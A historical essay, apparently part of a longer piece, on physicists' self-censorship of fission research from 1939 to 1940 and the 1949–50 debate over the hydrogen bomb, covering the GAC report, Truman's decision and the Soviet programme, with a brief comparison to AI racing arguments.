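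They were already doing so piecemeal. In February Szilard had asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress a new measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, but Pegram, who had decided for publication a year earlier, now asked Fermi to keep it secret. In May Louis Turner, at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper explaining how a reactor might turn ordinary uranium into a new element capable of fission, plutonium. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication by implying that an official system of secrecy was on its way, which was not yet true.

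A gap in the secrecy soon appeared. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner predicted. They had failed to see that their work had anything to do with fission weapons, and were not defying anybody. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

According to the Smyth Report, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee in April at a meeting of the National Research Council. He became chairman of the council's subcommittee on uranium and, around the beginning of June, began writing to journal editors on his own initiative to ask them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee then passed the paper round by post, released it if it seemed harmless, and otherwise let only a limited number of researchers see it.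 Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all publication on fission in the United States, with no government involvement.

Breit's plan resembled what Szilard had proposed in the spring of 1939, including the certificate of priority. It worked mainly because conditions had changed. France was collapsing while Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Halban and Kowarski escaped to England, and American scientists no longer had to fear that a rival in Paris would publish first. The British were keeping quiet for reasons of their own. Breit needed the consent of physicists in only one country, compared with four for Szilard.

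Involving editors also meant that secrecy no longer depended on every author recognising a dangerous result, as it had under a promise between laboratories. The letter from Berkeley had been published without anyone breaking such a promise. Now a physicist who had never heard of the agreement, or who did not realise that a result was sensitive, would still send the paper to a journal, where Breit's committee could catch it.

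This second halt held. Researchers who made the first plutonium at Berkeley wrote up their discovery in January 1941, but the paper did not appear until 1946. Wellerstein describes a gradual change from individual self-censorship to control through the journals, then to civilian government secrecy and, by 1943, to military secrecy. The scientists who started the restrictions expected them to be temporary, but restrictions that were easy to abandon in 1939 became hard to remove once institutions had formed around them.

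### What the withheld papers changed

The strongest claim for self-censorship concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon might work. Weart argues that publishing this result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, and could never obtain enough of it.

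Walther Bothe, who measured German graphite in Heidelberg in January 1941, usually gets the blame. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reworks his data and concludes that he was right about the graphite he had. It gives absorption, the likelihood that a nucleus will capture a neutron, in millibarns. The value for pure carbon is about 3.2. Bothe reported 9.2 for the best German graphite, and the paper's corrected value is 7.7, still well above the 4.1 of the graphite the Americans eventually used.

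Much of that excess came from boron, which captures neutrons so readily that a few parts per million can spoil graphite for a reactor. Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning a sample and measuring the ash. But some of the boron escaped during the burning, through a process nobody understood until the 1950s, so he attributed the absorption to the carbon itself. Heisenberg later claimed that Bothe had left air between the blocks, but this does not fit the numbers, because even 1% of air would have more than doubled the absorption.

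An American paper showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons might have made Bothe suspect his sample. Even without such a paper, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron in the same kind of graphite several months after Bothe's experiment, though Bothe apparently never learned of this directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's result and a better value for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe could have reached almost exactly the figure for pure carbon that the American project used.

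Knowing this would not have given Germany clean graphite. The American supply depended on petroleum coke from Pennsylvania with unusually little boron, and German manufacturers had lost their imports of American coke in January 1940. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that his company could have provided a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues think he probably meant heating the graphite to higher temperatures, which drives off many impurities but not boron.

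The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*, a summary of the same research, reports that equally poor test results in January 1941 discouraged Fermi, and that the Pennsylvania coke was found only later that year. The number that Pegram suppressed in 1940 was therefore much further from a finished recipe than Weart's account implies.

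Popp and colleagues go further and call the German choice of heavy water correct, given the available graphite and Germany's control of the world's only large heavy-water plant, in occupied Norway. They date the decision to May 1940 but also say that it rested on Bothe's measurement, which took place eight months later. If the May date is right, the decision cannot have rested on that measurement.

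The Berkeley letter is a better test of how much secrecy mattered, because Germany did get that information. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, had been thinking about a bomb made from element 93. He learned from the letter that element 93 decays into a long-lived element 94, later named plutonium. This was a large part of what Turner's unpublished paper would have told him. Yet a German army report of February 1942 shows that nobody in the uranium project had worked on element 94. German officials made no use of the most valuable clue in print, so they probably would not have done much more with a measurement of carbon.

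Withholding the results also hurt the Allies. Halban and Kowarski had settled on heavy water before they escaped, and the British followed them and came to see carbon as an unlikely choice. Publication could have led the British to a different approach too.

Outsiders could also learn something from the silence. During the war, TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little unclassified research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, is often said to have noticed that American work on fission had vanished from the journals, inferred that there was a secret bomb programme, and written to Stalin. The inference is plausible, but the anecdote is thin evidence that secrecy backfired without proof that the letter changed what the Soviet government did and that Stalin had no other source of the same information. Popp and colleagues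 report that Soviet scientists also made the reverse inference, concluding from a wartime book by Heisenberg on cosmic rays that Germany was not working on a bomb.

### Two verdicts on Szilard

Grace investigated whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk from it. According to MIRI's summary, which warns that nobody had independently vetted the conclusions, she found that his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. She also found that this may have mattered little, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The later work on graphite supports the second finding more than the first. But Szilard could not have known in 1940 that Germany would neglect plutonium, so secrecy could still have been a sensible precaution.

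Wellerstein told Grace that the first campaign had modest success, and that it was important because it made physicists think concretely about security and created their first serious system for reviewing papers before publication. He considers the campaign more important than Szilard's patent or the letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. He also says that the campaign primed other physicists to think about weapons. When Szilard asked colleagues to hide a result, he had to explain why it was dangerous, so those he persuaded also came to take the bomb more seriously.

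The two verdicts are compatible, since the campaign may have had little effect on Germany but a considerable effect on American science. Wellerstein's point still complicates the use of this case as evidence that a small group can halt a technology, because the lasting product of the halt was a set of institutions that helped the United States build the bomb.

### Denying knowledge to a rival

Szilard proposed that physicists stop publishing research on chain reactions, to keep Germany from learning what he and his colleagues were learning. He never proposed that they stop the research, and the cooperating laboratories would have gone on exchanging results in manuscript.

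In *AI 2027*, a close rival is the main argument against slowing down, whereas in 1939 fear of Germany was the main argument for secrecy, because secrecy slows those who lack the information and hinders those who have it comparatively little. Scientists who agreed in June 1940 to delay publishing might still have refused to stop their experiments. The case is therefore a fair test of whether competing groups can coordinate, but much weaker evidence of whether any of them would give up a weapon.

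The same people were soon pressing for faster work. By July 1939 Szilard had calculated that graphite and uranium looked very promising together. He, Wigner and Teller got Einstein's warning to Roosevelt, and that October they made their case to Briggs's committee in Washington, where an army officer told them that morale, not weapons, wins wars. They came away with a promise of $6,000, mostly for graphite. By Szilard's recollection, nobody in the United States ran a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. This was the closest the episode came to a real pause. Official indifference and a shortage of money caused it, and it frustrated Szilard, even though he had asked for secrecy.

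Szilard used his own withheld paper to put pressure on the government. He planned to publish it unless the government both asked him not to and took some action on uranium. In March 1940, Einstein said in a letter that went on to Roosevelt that the paper would appear in print unless someone held it up. The committee met again in April and asked Szilard to wait. That November he joined Columbia's payroll, on a $40,000 government contract to develop the reactor described in the unpublished paper.

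## Restraint by expert advice: the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, whose members included Fermi and Rabi, whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee recommended against the work itself. Its advice is therefore a more direct test of whether people will forgo a weapon that a rival may build than Szilard's campaign against publishing research.

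### A weapon that nobody knew how to build

The size of a fission bomb is limited because too much uranium or plutonium in one place starts to react before the bomb goes off. The Super would get its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Its main fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that industry could extract fairly cheaply. Deuterium nuclei fuse only at enormous temperatures. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), a background paper for Congress, explains that the most promising way to reach them was to set off an atomic bomb beside the fuel.

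Once a design could ignite the fuel, adding more fuel would make the explosion bigger. The GAC expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs. The area destroyed rises with roughly the two-thirds power of the energy released, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful would devastate about 100 times the area, and one 100 times as powerful about 20 times.

The hard part was igniting the fuel. By February 1944 physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, ignites more easily. But reactors had to make it by bombarding lithium with neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium, so making the tritium for each Super would mean giving up enough plutonium for several atomic bombs.

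The only convincing test of the design was to build the bomb's essential parts and fire them. The GAC put the chance of success within five years at better than even if the country made a concerted effort. Robert Serber, a leading theorist at Berkeley, already believed that the Super as then conceived would never work. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) shows that in August 1950 the laboratory still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible.

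### Four years of changing minds

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of the main participants in the debate over the Super changed sides at least once, and that Edward Teller was the most consistent. This contradicts the familiar story, in which Teller and Ernest Lawrence always favoured the Super and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, always opposed it.

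During the war Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended developing the Super in peacetime. In September 1945, after Hiroshima, they joined Lawrence and Arthur Compton on a panel that advised against it. Compton wrote that the panel would prefer defeat in war to a victory won at such a human cost. Then negotiations with the Soviet Union over international control of atomic energy failed, and in February 1947 Fermi urged the new Atomic Energy Commission to take the weapon up again. Oppenheimer objected weakly and went along. Compton later reversed himself too.

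The work that followed was slow. Teller recalled that between 1947 and 1949 only three senior physicists worked on the Super, for a combined eleven months, with two or three helpers doing calculations. The GAC approved of this pace, and nobody in the military had said they wanted the weapon. So in the summer of 1949 the United States was working on a hydrogen bomb but not racing to build one. GAC members later had to explain why they opposed speeding up a programme they had supported.

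### The Soviet test and the campaign for a crash programme

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up debris from it over the North Pacific in September. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven*, the notes to a history of the bomb physicists, record that more than three weeks after the explosion the CIA still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. Los Alamos had based its plans on a Soviet bomb in 1952. John Manley, the laboratory's associate director, concluded that Americans knew so little about Soviet work that they should stop assuming any timetable for it.

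Oppenheimer reported in late September that the GAC's members doubted they could predict how the public and the government would react, and that they preferred to make no new recommendations yet. They expected to take up the matter in December.

On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed an effort on the Super comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. He made sure his memorandum reached the President and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez reached the same view independently. They talked to Teller at Los Alamos on 7 October, and on 10 October they told McMahon in Washington that the Soviet Union might already be ahead.

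They had no direct evidence of this. They pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on the relevant light elements, and that a country unable to match America's output of atomic bombs had a strong incentive to try for a bigger weapon. A week later Senator McMahon turned this inference about Soviet motives into a warning to the Atomic Energy Commission that there was reason to fear the Soviet Union had given the Super top priority.

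### The weekend of 29–30 October

The commission brought the GAC's meeting forward to late October. Oppenheimer chaired it, and eight of the nine members came. James Conant, the president of Harvard, had the most prestige, and Fermi was the greatest scientist. The others were Rabi; Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech; Cyril Smith, a metallurgist; Hartley Rowe, an engineer and executive at the United Fruit Company; and Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a great effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should not make one.

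The commission asked mostly practical questions. Should it concentrate on building more fission bombs, or pursue the Super, which would compete with them for neutrons? Would the United States use a Super if it had one? Would one be worth two existing bombs, or five, or fifty? What money, facilities and scientific talent would it require?

On Friday, before the formal meeting, George Kennan of the State Department described the Soviet situation. The physicist Hans Bethe then explained the technical obstacles. Serber, who had come to support Lawrence's plan for a new reactor, was glad not to have to discuss a bomb he thought would fail. On Saturday morning the commissioners joined the committee to hear from the military. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the Super's main value would be psychological. The officers had not agreed which targets would need the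 Super, or how many atomic bombs they would give up to get it.

Opinion on the committee shifted a long way in nine days, some of it overnight. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Conant was already saying that the country would build it over his dead body. On Saturday afternoon Conant flatly opposed it on moral grounds, and Rowe and Smith supported him. Fermi still thought the United States had to explore it, and Rabi disagreed with Conant entirely. On Sunday all eight signed one of the two statements against it. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, told Conant afterwards that without him the committee might well have favoured the Super, and several members also remembered Conant as the leader. One determined person can sway a group this small, and an absent member or a different chairman might have changed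 the result.

### What the report recommended

In Part I of its report, the General Advisory Committee called for more nuclear weapons. It wanted the commission to study expanding uranium and plutonium production, to intensify work on battlefield atomic weapons, and to start a project to produce neutrons. It also backed the booster, a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel added to strengthen the blast. The committee was proposing another way to arm the country, so the country would give up less by not developing the hydrogen bomb.

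Part II describes the Super, and Part III gives the shared conclusion that an all-out effort to develop it would be wrong at that moment. All eight members hoped the country could find a way to avoid developing the weapon. They asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy, including an explanation that nobody could explore the weapon without developing and test-firing it.

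The members divided over what to promise and wrote two annexes. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others signed the one that renounced the bomb without qualification. In the other, Fermi and Rabi wanted the President to call the development wrong on ethical principle when he proposed the international pledge. They believed existing methods would probably detect a test by anyone who cheated, so the pledge could work without inspectors. Rabi conceded in 1984 that this idea, in effect a verifiable ban on thermonuclear tests, should have filled many pages rather than a few sentences. According to the Brotherhood of the Bomb notes, Oppenheimer signed the majority annex because he thought Fermi and Rabi's intruded on the State Department's business.

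Galison and Bernstein find the two positions hard to reconcile. If atomic bombs were an adequate reply to a Soviet Super, as both groups wrote, it is unclear why the minority wanted American restraint to depend on a Soviet promise. But if restraint did require a Soviet promise, the majority's unconditional promise looks unsafe. Neither group addressed the other's argument, probably in part because the weekend was rushed.

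### Three kinds of reason

The committee's technical argument was its weakest. The design might fail after many expensive tests, but a better-than-even chance of success would usually justify trying for an important weapon. McMahon also suspected that the five-year estimate was meant to dampen urgency, and told Truman that intensive work might succeed by early 1952.

The military argument against the Super was that its extra destructive power would add little. DuBridge calculated in December that a Super might devastate 100 times the area of an atomic bomb, but that about thirty atomic bombs could do the same damage to any realistic target, because several small explosions spread over a city waste less of their force. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. It would thus take the place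 of eight atomic bombs and do the damage of thirty. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge put the Super's advantage per unit of area at only a factor of two or three. He added that ships could deliver bombs of any size, which threatened America, with its many important port cities, more than the Soviet Union.

McMahon, in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, a letter of 21 November, argued that opponents could not consistently call the Super unique and also doubt its military value. If it did no more than existing weapons, they had no reason to single it out, and if it was in a class of its own, its military value could hardly be doubtful. But a weapon can be uniquely dangerous to civilians and still add little against military targets, if most of its additional power falls on people whom nobody has a military reason to kill. This reply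 works only if there are few suitable targets, and McMahon listed many, among them fleets, oil fields, groups of airstrips and troops preparing for an invasion. He also argued that a few Supers dropped on the largest cities would free hundreds of atomic bombs for use against air bases at the same moment, leaving the enemy less able to strike back. DuBridge's sums about area do not account for this effect of timing.

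The committee's moral objection was that nobody could use the Super against military installations alone, so building it would take the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had. The majority wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". McMahon saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that killed as many people, and he cited the raids on Hamburg and Tokyo. DuBridge replied, without claiming that the atomic bomb was moral, that a country with a bad moral position should try to improve it.

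The moral argument was the least vulnerable of these to new facts, and the least likely to persuade people who feared losing a war. The military argument mattered more to the outcome, because a President who accepted it could have given up the Super at little risk. If he rejected it, giving up the Super would have meant risking defeat for the sake of principle.

### From the commission to the President

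The commissioners considered the report on 9 November and split three to two. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the memorandum they sent to Truman, records that Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted the United States to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the Super if that approach failed and the Defense Department agreed.

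The commission normally decided for itself, after consulting the Defense Department, whether to develop new types of weapon. This time its members thought the consequences were so great that they had a duty to refer the question to the President. The opponents passed the decision on even though they held a majority, with three commissioners. They had little choice, because the Joint Committee was preparing to act within weeks and some of its members had just returned enthusiastic from Berkeley and Los Alamos. A refusal by the three commissioners would probably not have lasted beyond the first hearing.

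Smyth made the best case for treating a refusal as provisional. He told Truman that a decision not to proceed would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, and suggested an early review if new negotiations with the Soviet Union failed. His notes to Strauss show how uncertain he was. Strauss asked whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try, and Smyth answered yes to both. When Strauss asked whether the United States could afford to be without one, Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked in return whether it could afford the international situation it was helping to create.

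The GAC members went home after their meeting, and Rabi later regretted that they had. Strauss, Teller, Lawrence and McMahon, meanwhile, worked to reverse the advice. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. They wrote that the military considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing the weapon. Their only evidence about the Soviet Union was that it might be able to build one.

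In early December the GAC met again, and none of the eight changed their minds. Galison and Bernstein consider this the high point of the opposition, when the Super was in technical trouble and plans for it seemed doomed. But by then Truman had handed the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Lilienthal opposed the Super and Johnson leaned towards it, so Acheson's view would be decisive.

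Acheson consulted widely, hearing Kennan's objections and the case for the weapon from Kennan's successor, Paul Nitze. He also met Oppenheimer privately and came away baffled, asking an associate, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" Oppenheimer then apparently gave up hope of stopping the Super and dropped a plan to appeal directly to Truman. The special committee hardly deliberated. It met on 22 December and not again until 31 January, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other.

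The Joint Chiefs sent a longer paper that put the cost of developing a single weapon to test feasibility at $100–200 million. Truman thought the paper "made a lot of sense". On 27 January Smyth hinted to Congress's Joint Committee that he might now support the bomb, and Pike reportedly no longer knew what he thought. Lilienthal's was the only certain vote left from the commission's majority against the Super.

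On 31 January the special committee unanimously recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, with Lilienthal reluctantly agreeing. Johnson already had a 12:30 appointment with Truman, and the three men took their report to the President, who approved it in seven minutes. Truman had been moving towards that answer for weeks, so the length of the meeting is weak evidence of how carefully he had thought. It does show that the last small group to discuss the Super did not decide its fate.

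### Leaks, and a spy arrested too late to matter

The GAC had asked for a public explanation, but the public first heard of the dispute through a senator's slip on television. The *Washington Post* reported it on the front page on 18 November. Truman responded by forbidding government employees and scientific advisers to discuss the subject publicly. More details appeared in January, and people outside the government, including the chemist Harold Urey and the financier Bernard Baruch, called for the bomb. Because of Truman's order, the advisers who had written the case against it could not answer them publicly.

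Secrecy therefore hurt one side more than the other, but it did not prevent all public discussion. In January Arthur Compton publicly called for an open debate, although he favoured the bomb. In February Oppenheimer told a national television audience that it was dangerous to base such decisions on secret facts. An essay in The New York Review of Books thus goes too far in claiming that there was no public discussion before the decision and no audible complaint afterwards about how Truman made it.

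Openness probably would not have changed the result. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73% in favour of the bomb and 18% against. But about half of those asked also preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding, which was close to what Dean and Strauss had proposed in private. The leaks probably affected the date more than the decision. Johnson told the other two members on 31 January that every hour counted because of the pressure in Congress.

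The arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, came too late to prompt Truman's decision, though writers sometimes connect the two. British police arrested Fuchs on 2 February, two days after the announcement, and the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists a memorandum about him under 13 February. A few officials may have known of the investigation in January, but the public shock came after the decision. The arrest did strengthen the case for hurrying, because Fuchs had attended a conference on the Super in April 1946 and knew what the Americans were thinking at the time.

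### Why the advice failed

The GAC had no veto, so its advice could be overruled, but the committee still had considerable influence. The commission had followed its advice on the Super for nearly three years. The October report had an immediate effect, and Teller complained in November that it had checked the growing enthusiasm at Los Alamos. The GAC's advice helped to hold off a crash programme for about three months, but it lost its influence when people with more authority took an interest.

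The advisers also had power because the country needed physicists to build the weapon. Rabi said during the October meeting that the government would decide to go ahead and that the only question was who would be willing to join. The commissioners warned Truman that an all-out programme might not find enough support among scientists unless their leaders understood and backed the policy. Bethe had already turned Teller down after a long talk with Victor Weisskopf, which persuaded him that the world left by a war fought with hydrogen bombs would not be worth preserving. Refusals like his could slow the work. But Lawrence, Alvarez and most physicists at Los Alamos were eager, and no agreement bound the others to stay away.

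Opponents of the GAC also made an argument that was hard to answer. They said the Soviet Union would build the Super anyway, so the United States would give up a weapon and get nothing for it. The majority replied that building one would not deter the Soviets and that the United States could retaliate against an attack with atomic bombs. This defends going without the Super but gives no reason to think the Soviets would do the same. Oppenheimer did give one over lunch on the Saturday, telling Alvarez that the Soviets would build it if the Americans did, but not otherwise. He had no more evidence for this than Alvarez had for the opposite view.

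In Washington, a mistaken decision to abstain from the Super would have looked worse than a mistaken decision to build it. Everyone would have known whom to blame if the United States abstained and the Soviets tested one, whereas nobody could ever have proved that the Soviets would have held back if the United States had. Acheson, already under attack for "losing" China to the Communists, had particular reason to worry about such blame. American intelligence analysts had also just underestimated how soon the Soviets would test an atomic bomb, and McMahon used that early test to dismiss the committee's doubts about a Soviet Super within ten years.

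*The H-Bomb Decision* (Schilling, 1961), subtitled "how to decide without actually choosing", argues instead that Truman took a limited step that left the larger questions open. Much of the record fits this reading. In his letter to Lilienthal of 31 January (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950), Truman ordered an assessment of whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible and left the scale and pace to the commission and the Defense Department. In his public announcement (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950), he told the commission to "continue" its work, a word Lilienthal had suggested. Nobody could yet design a thermonuclear bomb, so Truman could hardly have chosen to produce one.

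The step was bigger than it looked, however. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to say explicitly that the President was deferring any decision on production, but the sentence was removed after Johnson objected. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a later Defense Department memorandum, Foster recalls that Truman's letter also ordered work at the same time on the bomb's casing and mechanism and on the means of carrying it, which is preparation for having the weapon. The GAC had also warned that nobody could study this weapon without building and firing one.

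Officials saw the problem at the time. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategic review that Truman ordered the same day, quotes an earlier document on whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge the more fundamental decisions. Schilling's reading is therefore better as an explanation of why the choice was easy than as a description of its effects. Both Smyth and Truman claimed to be keeping options open, but Smyth's version required the President to defend a refusal in public, whereas Truman's let the work proceed until somebody found a reason to stop it. A 1952 proposal to delay the first test was an attempt to provide such a reason.

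### What it cost the advisers

Some GAC members considered resigning when Lilienthal brought them the news on the afternoon of 31 January, but he urged them to stay. At a security hearing in 1954, government counsel used the October report against Oppenheimer, though his stand on the Super was only part of the case. The commission withdrew his clearance and declared him a security risk.

Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* prints some of the questioning. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, then had to admit he had signed a statement saying a Super should never be produced. He also said nobody had known Seaborg's views before the meeting, but counsel then produced Seaborg's letter. This may have been an honest lapse, since Smyth remembered Oppenheimer reading the letter aloud in 1949, and Manley thought its wording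 so hedged that anyone might forget it.

By some accounts, Conant lost his chance to become president of the National Academy of Sciences because of his opposition. In 1957, Oppenheimer suggested to Schilling that going along with Conant had been a mistake. He recalled that his secretary had read the report in October 1949, noticed that it differed from his earlier position, and predicted that it would get him into a lot of trouble.

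## Whether American restraint would have slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb

In January 1950, nobody in Washington could check whether the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb and gain an advantage if the United States held back. Historians now know what each country was working on then and what it exploded over the next six years, so they can at least estimate how much restraint would have hurt the United States.

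### What the two countries tested

The design the GAC argued about never worked. It was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb at one end. In 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett indicated that it would fail. In January 1951 Ulam thought of using one atomic explosion to compress a separate store of fusion fuel. Teller then proposed doing this with the radiation from the first explosion. The Soviet weapons physicist Goncharov thinks both countries worked as fast as anyone could have expected on such a difficult problem (*Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, 1997).

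| Date | Country and test | Energy released (equivalent in TNT) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | US, Mike | 10 megatons | Two-stage, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| 16 November 1952 | US, King | 500 kilotons | Fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | USSR, RDS-6s ("Joe 4" to the Americans) | 400 kilotons | Single-stage, with layers of fission and fusion material |
| 1 March 1954 | US, Bravo | 15 megatons | Two-stage, easily adapted for aircraft |
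| 22 November 1955 | USSR, RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Two-stage, dropped from an aircraft |

Soviet designers called the 1953 device the Sloika, after a layered pastry. Chemical explosives squeezed a ball of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, and neutrons from the fusion reactions split more of the uranium. About 80% of its energy came from fission, roughly the same share as in the American Mike device (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*). American experts often say that the Sloika was not a true hydrogen bomb, but its more important difference from Mike was its reliance on chemical explosives, which are too weak to compress a much larger ball properly. A ball large enough to yield several megatons would also not have fitted inside a bomber.

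In a two-stage weapon, a fission bomb sits at one end of a heavy case and a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other. Radiation from the bomb fills the case and compresses the capsule far more strongly than chemical explosives could. Designers can make the explosion bigger by adding fuel. The Soviet bomb of November 1955 fitted into the same casing as the Sloika and released four times as much energy, even though its designers had halved its power for safety.

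The size of the American lead depends on which tests one compares. Mike came three years before the first Soviet two-stage test, but Bravo, which was much closer to a usable weapon, came only twenty months before it. The Soviet Union dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft six months before the United States first did so in May 1956.

### York's alternative histories

The physicist Herbert York used these dates in a 1975 Scientific American article to work out what might have happened if Truman had followed the GAC's advice. He considered two alternative histories, and in both the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and tests the Sloika on schedule in August 1953. The United States does everything else the GAC recommended, including work on boosters and better fission bombs.

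York argues that the Sloika would not have put the Soviet Union ahead. Bethe had suggested a very large fission bomb as a substitute for the Super, and the United States tested one, King, in November 1952. It could probably have done so earlier, because the test series was timed to when the more complicated Mike device would be ready. The Sloika would only have let the Soviets match the damage the United States could do with a single bomb.

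American scientists would have detected the Sloika test and known at once that it was partly thermonuclear. York expects that the government would then have started a crash programme, with broader support than the 1950 programme had. At the pace of the real programme, the United States would have tested a two-stage device by April 1956. But York thinks the work would probably have gone faster, because theorists would have kept working on the Super, the 1951 booster test would have provided data on fusion, and fast computers, which barely existed in 1950, were running well by 1953. He therefore puts the first American test of a two-stage device between September 1955 and April 1956.

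In York's "worst plausible" history, the Soviets test their own two-stage bomb in November 1955, as they really did, and the United States is between two months ahead and five months behind. York says that a gap of a few months at this stage would not have mattered, because turning a successful test into a large stock of weapons usually takes several years and the United States had greater capacity to produce them.

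In the alternative history York considers most probable, the Soviet test comes in 1957 or 1958, well after the American one. Without the Mike test, Soviet physicists would not have known that a much better design was possible, and they would not have had Mike's fallout to study. York suspects they would have needed some years longer to find the design themselves.

York also allows for a better outcome, in which neither country invents the weapon until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev are in power, and they agree to control it. He thinks the odds of this were much less than even, but that the chance would have been worth a small risk. He may be too hopeful about Eisenhower. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the opportunities Eisenhower missed in his first term were largely in arms control.

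York's case is weakest where it relies on the Sloika test of August 1953 as a warning. Suppose the Soviets had skipped the Sloika and gone straight to a two-stage bomb in November 1955. If the United States had started its crash programme only then and taken 33 months, as it did between Truman's order and Mike, it would have been nearly three years behind. York thinks the American stock of fission bombs would have kept the country safe even if the Soviets got the Super first. But this is the GAC's military argument, so York's dates would not reassure someone who, like McMahon, had already rejected it.

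### What Soviet leaders had decided by January 1950

Andrei Sakharov, who invented the Sloika, thought American restraint would have made no difference. In his memoirs he says that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the nuclear programme, already understood what the weapon could do. He believed they would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on either way. Sakharov knew the programme from the inside, and by the time he wrote this he had become a famous critic of the Soviet government. But he only moved to the weapons laboratory in March 1950 and had no part in the leaders' decisions before then, so his account of their thinking is an informed judgement rather than first-hand testimony.

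The archives support him on how early the work began. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* shows that intelligence about the Super reached Moscow in 1945 and that a small group of theorists started studying fusion weapons in June 1946. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the American design. Stalin had a translation within six weeks, and in June the government ordered a feasibility study of a hydrogen bomb. Sakharov thought of the Sloika that autumn. By March 1949 his colleague Vitaly Ginzburg had proposed lithium deuteride, a solid fuel much easier to handle than liquid deuterium. Soviet scientists therefore had both main ideas behind the 1953 bomb months before the GAC met.

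Soviet scientists did not yet have an order to build a hydrogen bomb. Officials had received recommendations for a larger programme by the middle of 1949, but Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* says that the country's leaders put off any new decision until Truman's announcement. Within four days of the announcement, a Soviet committee took up the hydrogen bomb. On 26 February 1950 the government ordered the development of a one-megaton hydrogen bomb, the Sloika, weighing no more than five tons, with a test of a smaller model in June 1952.

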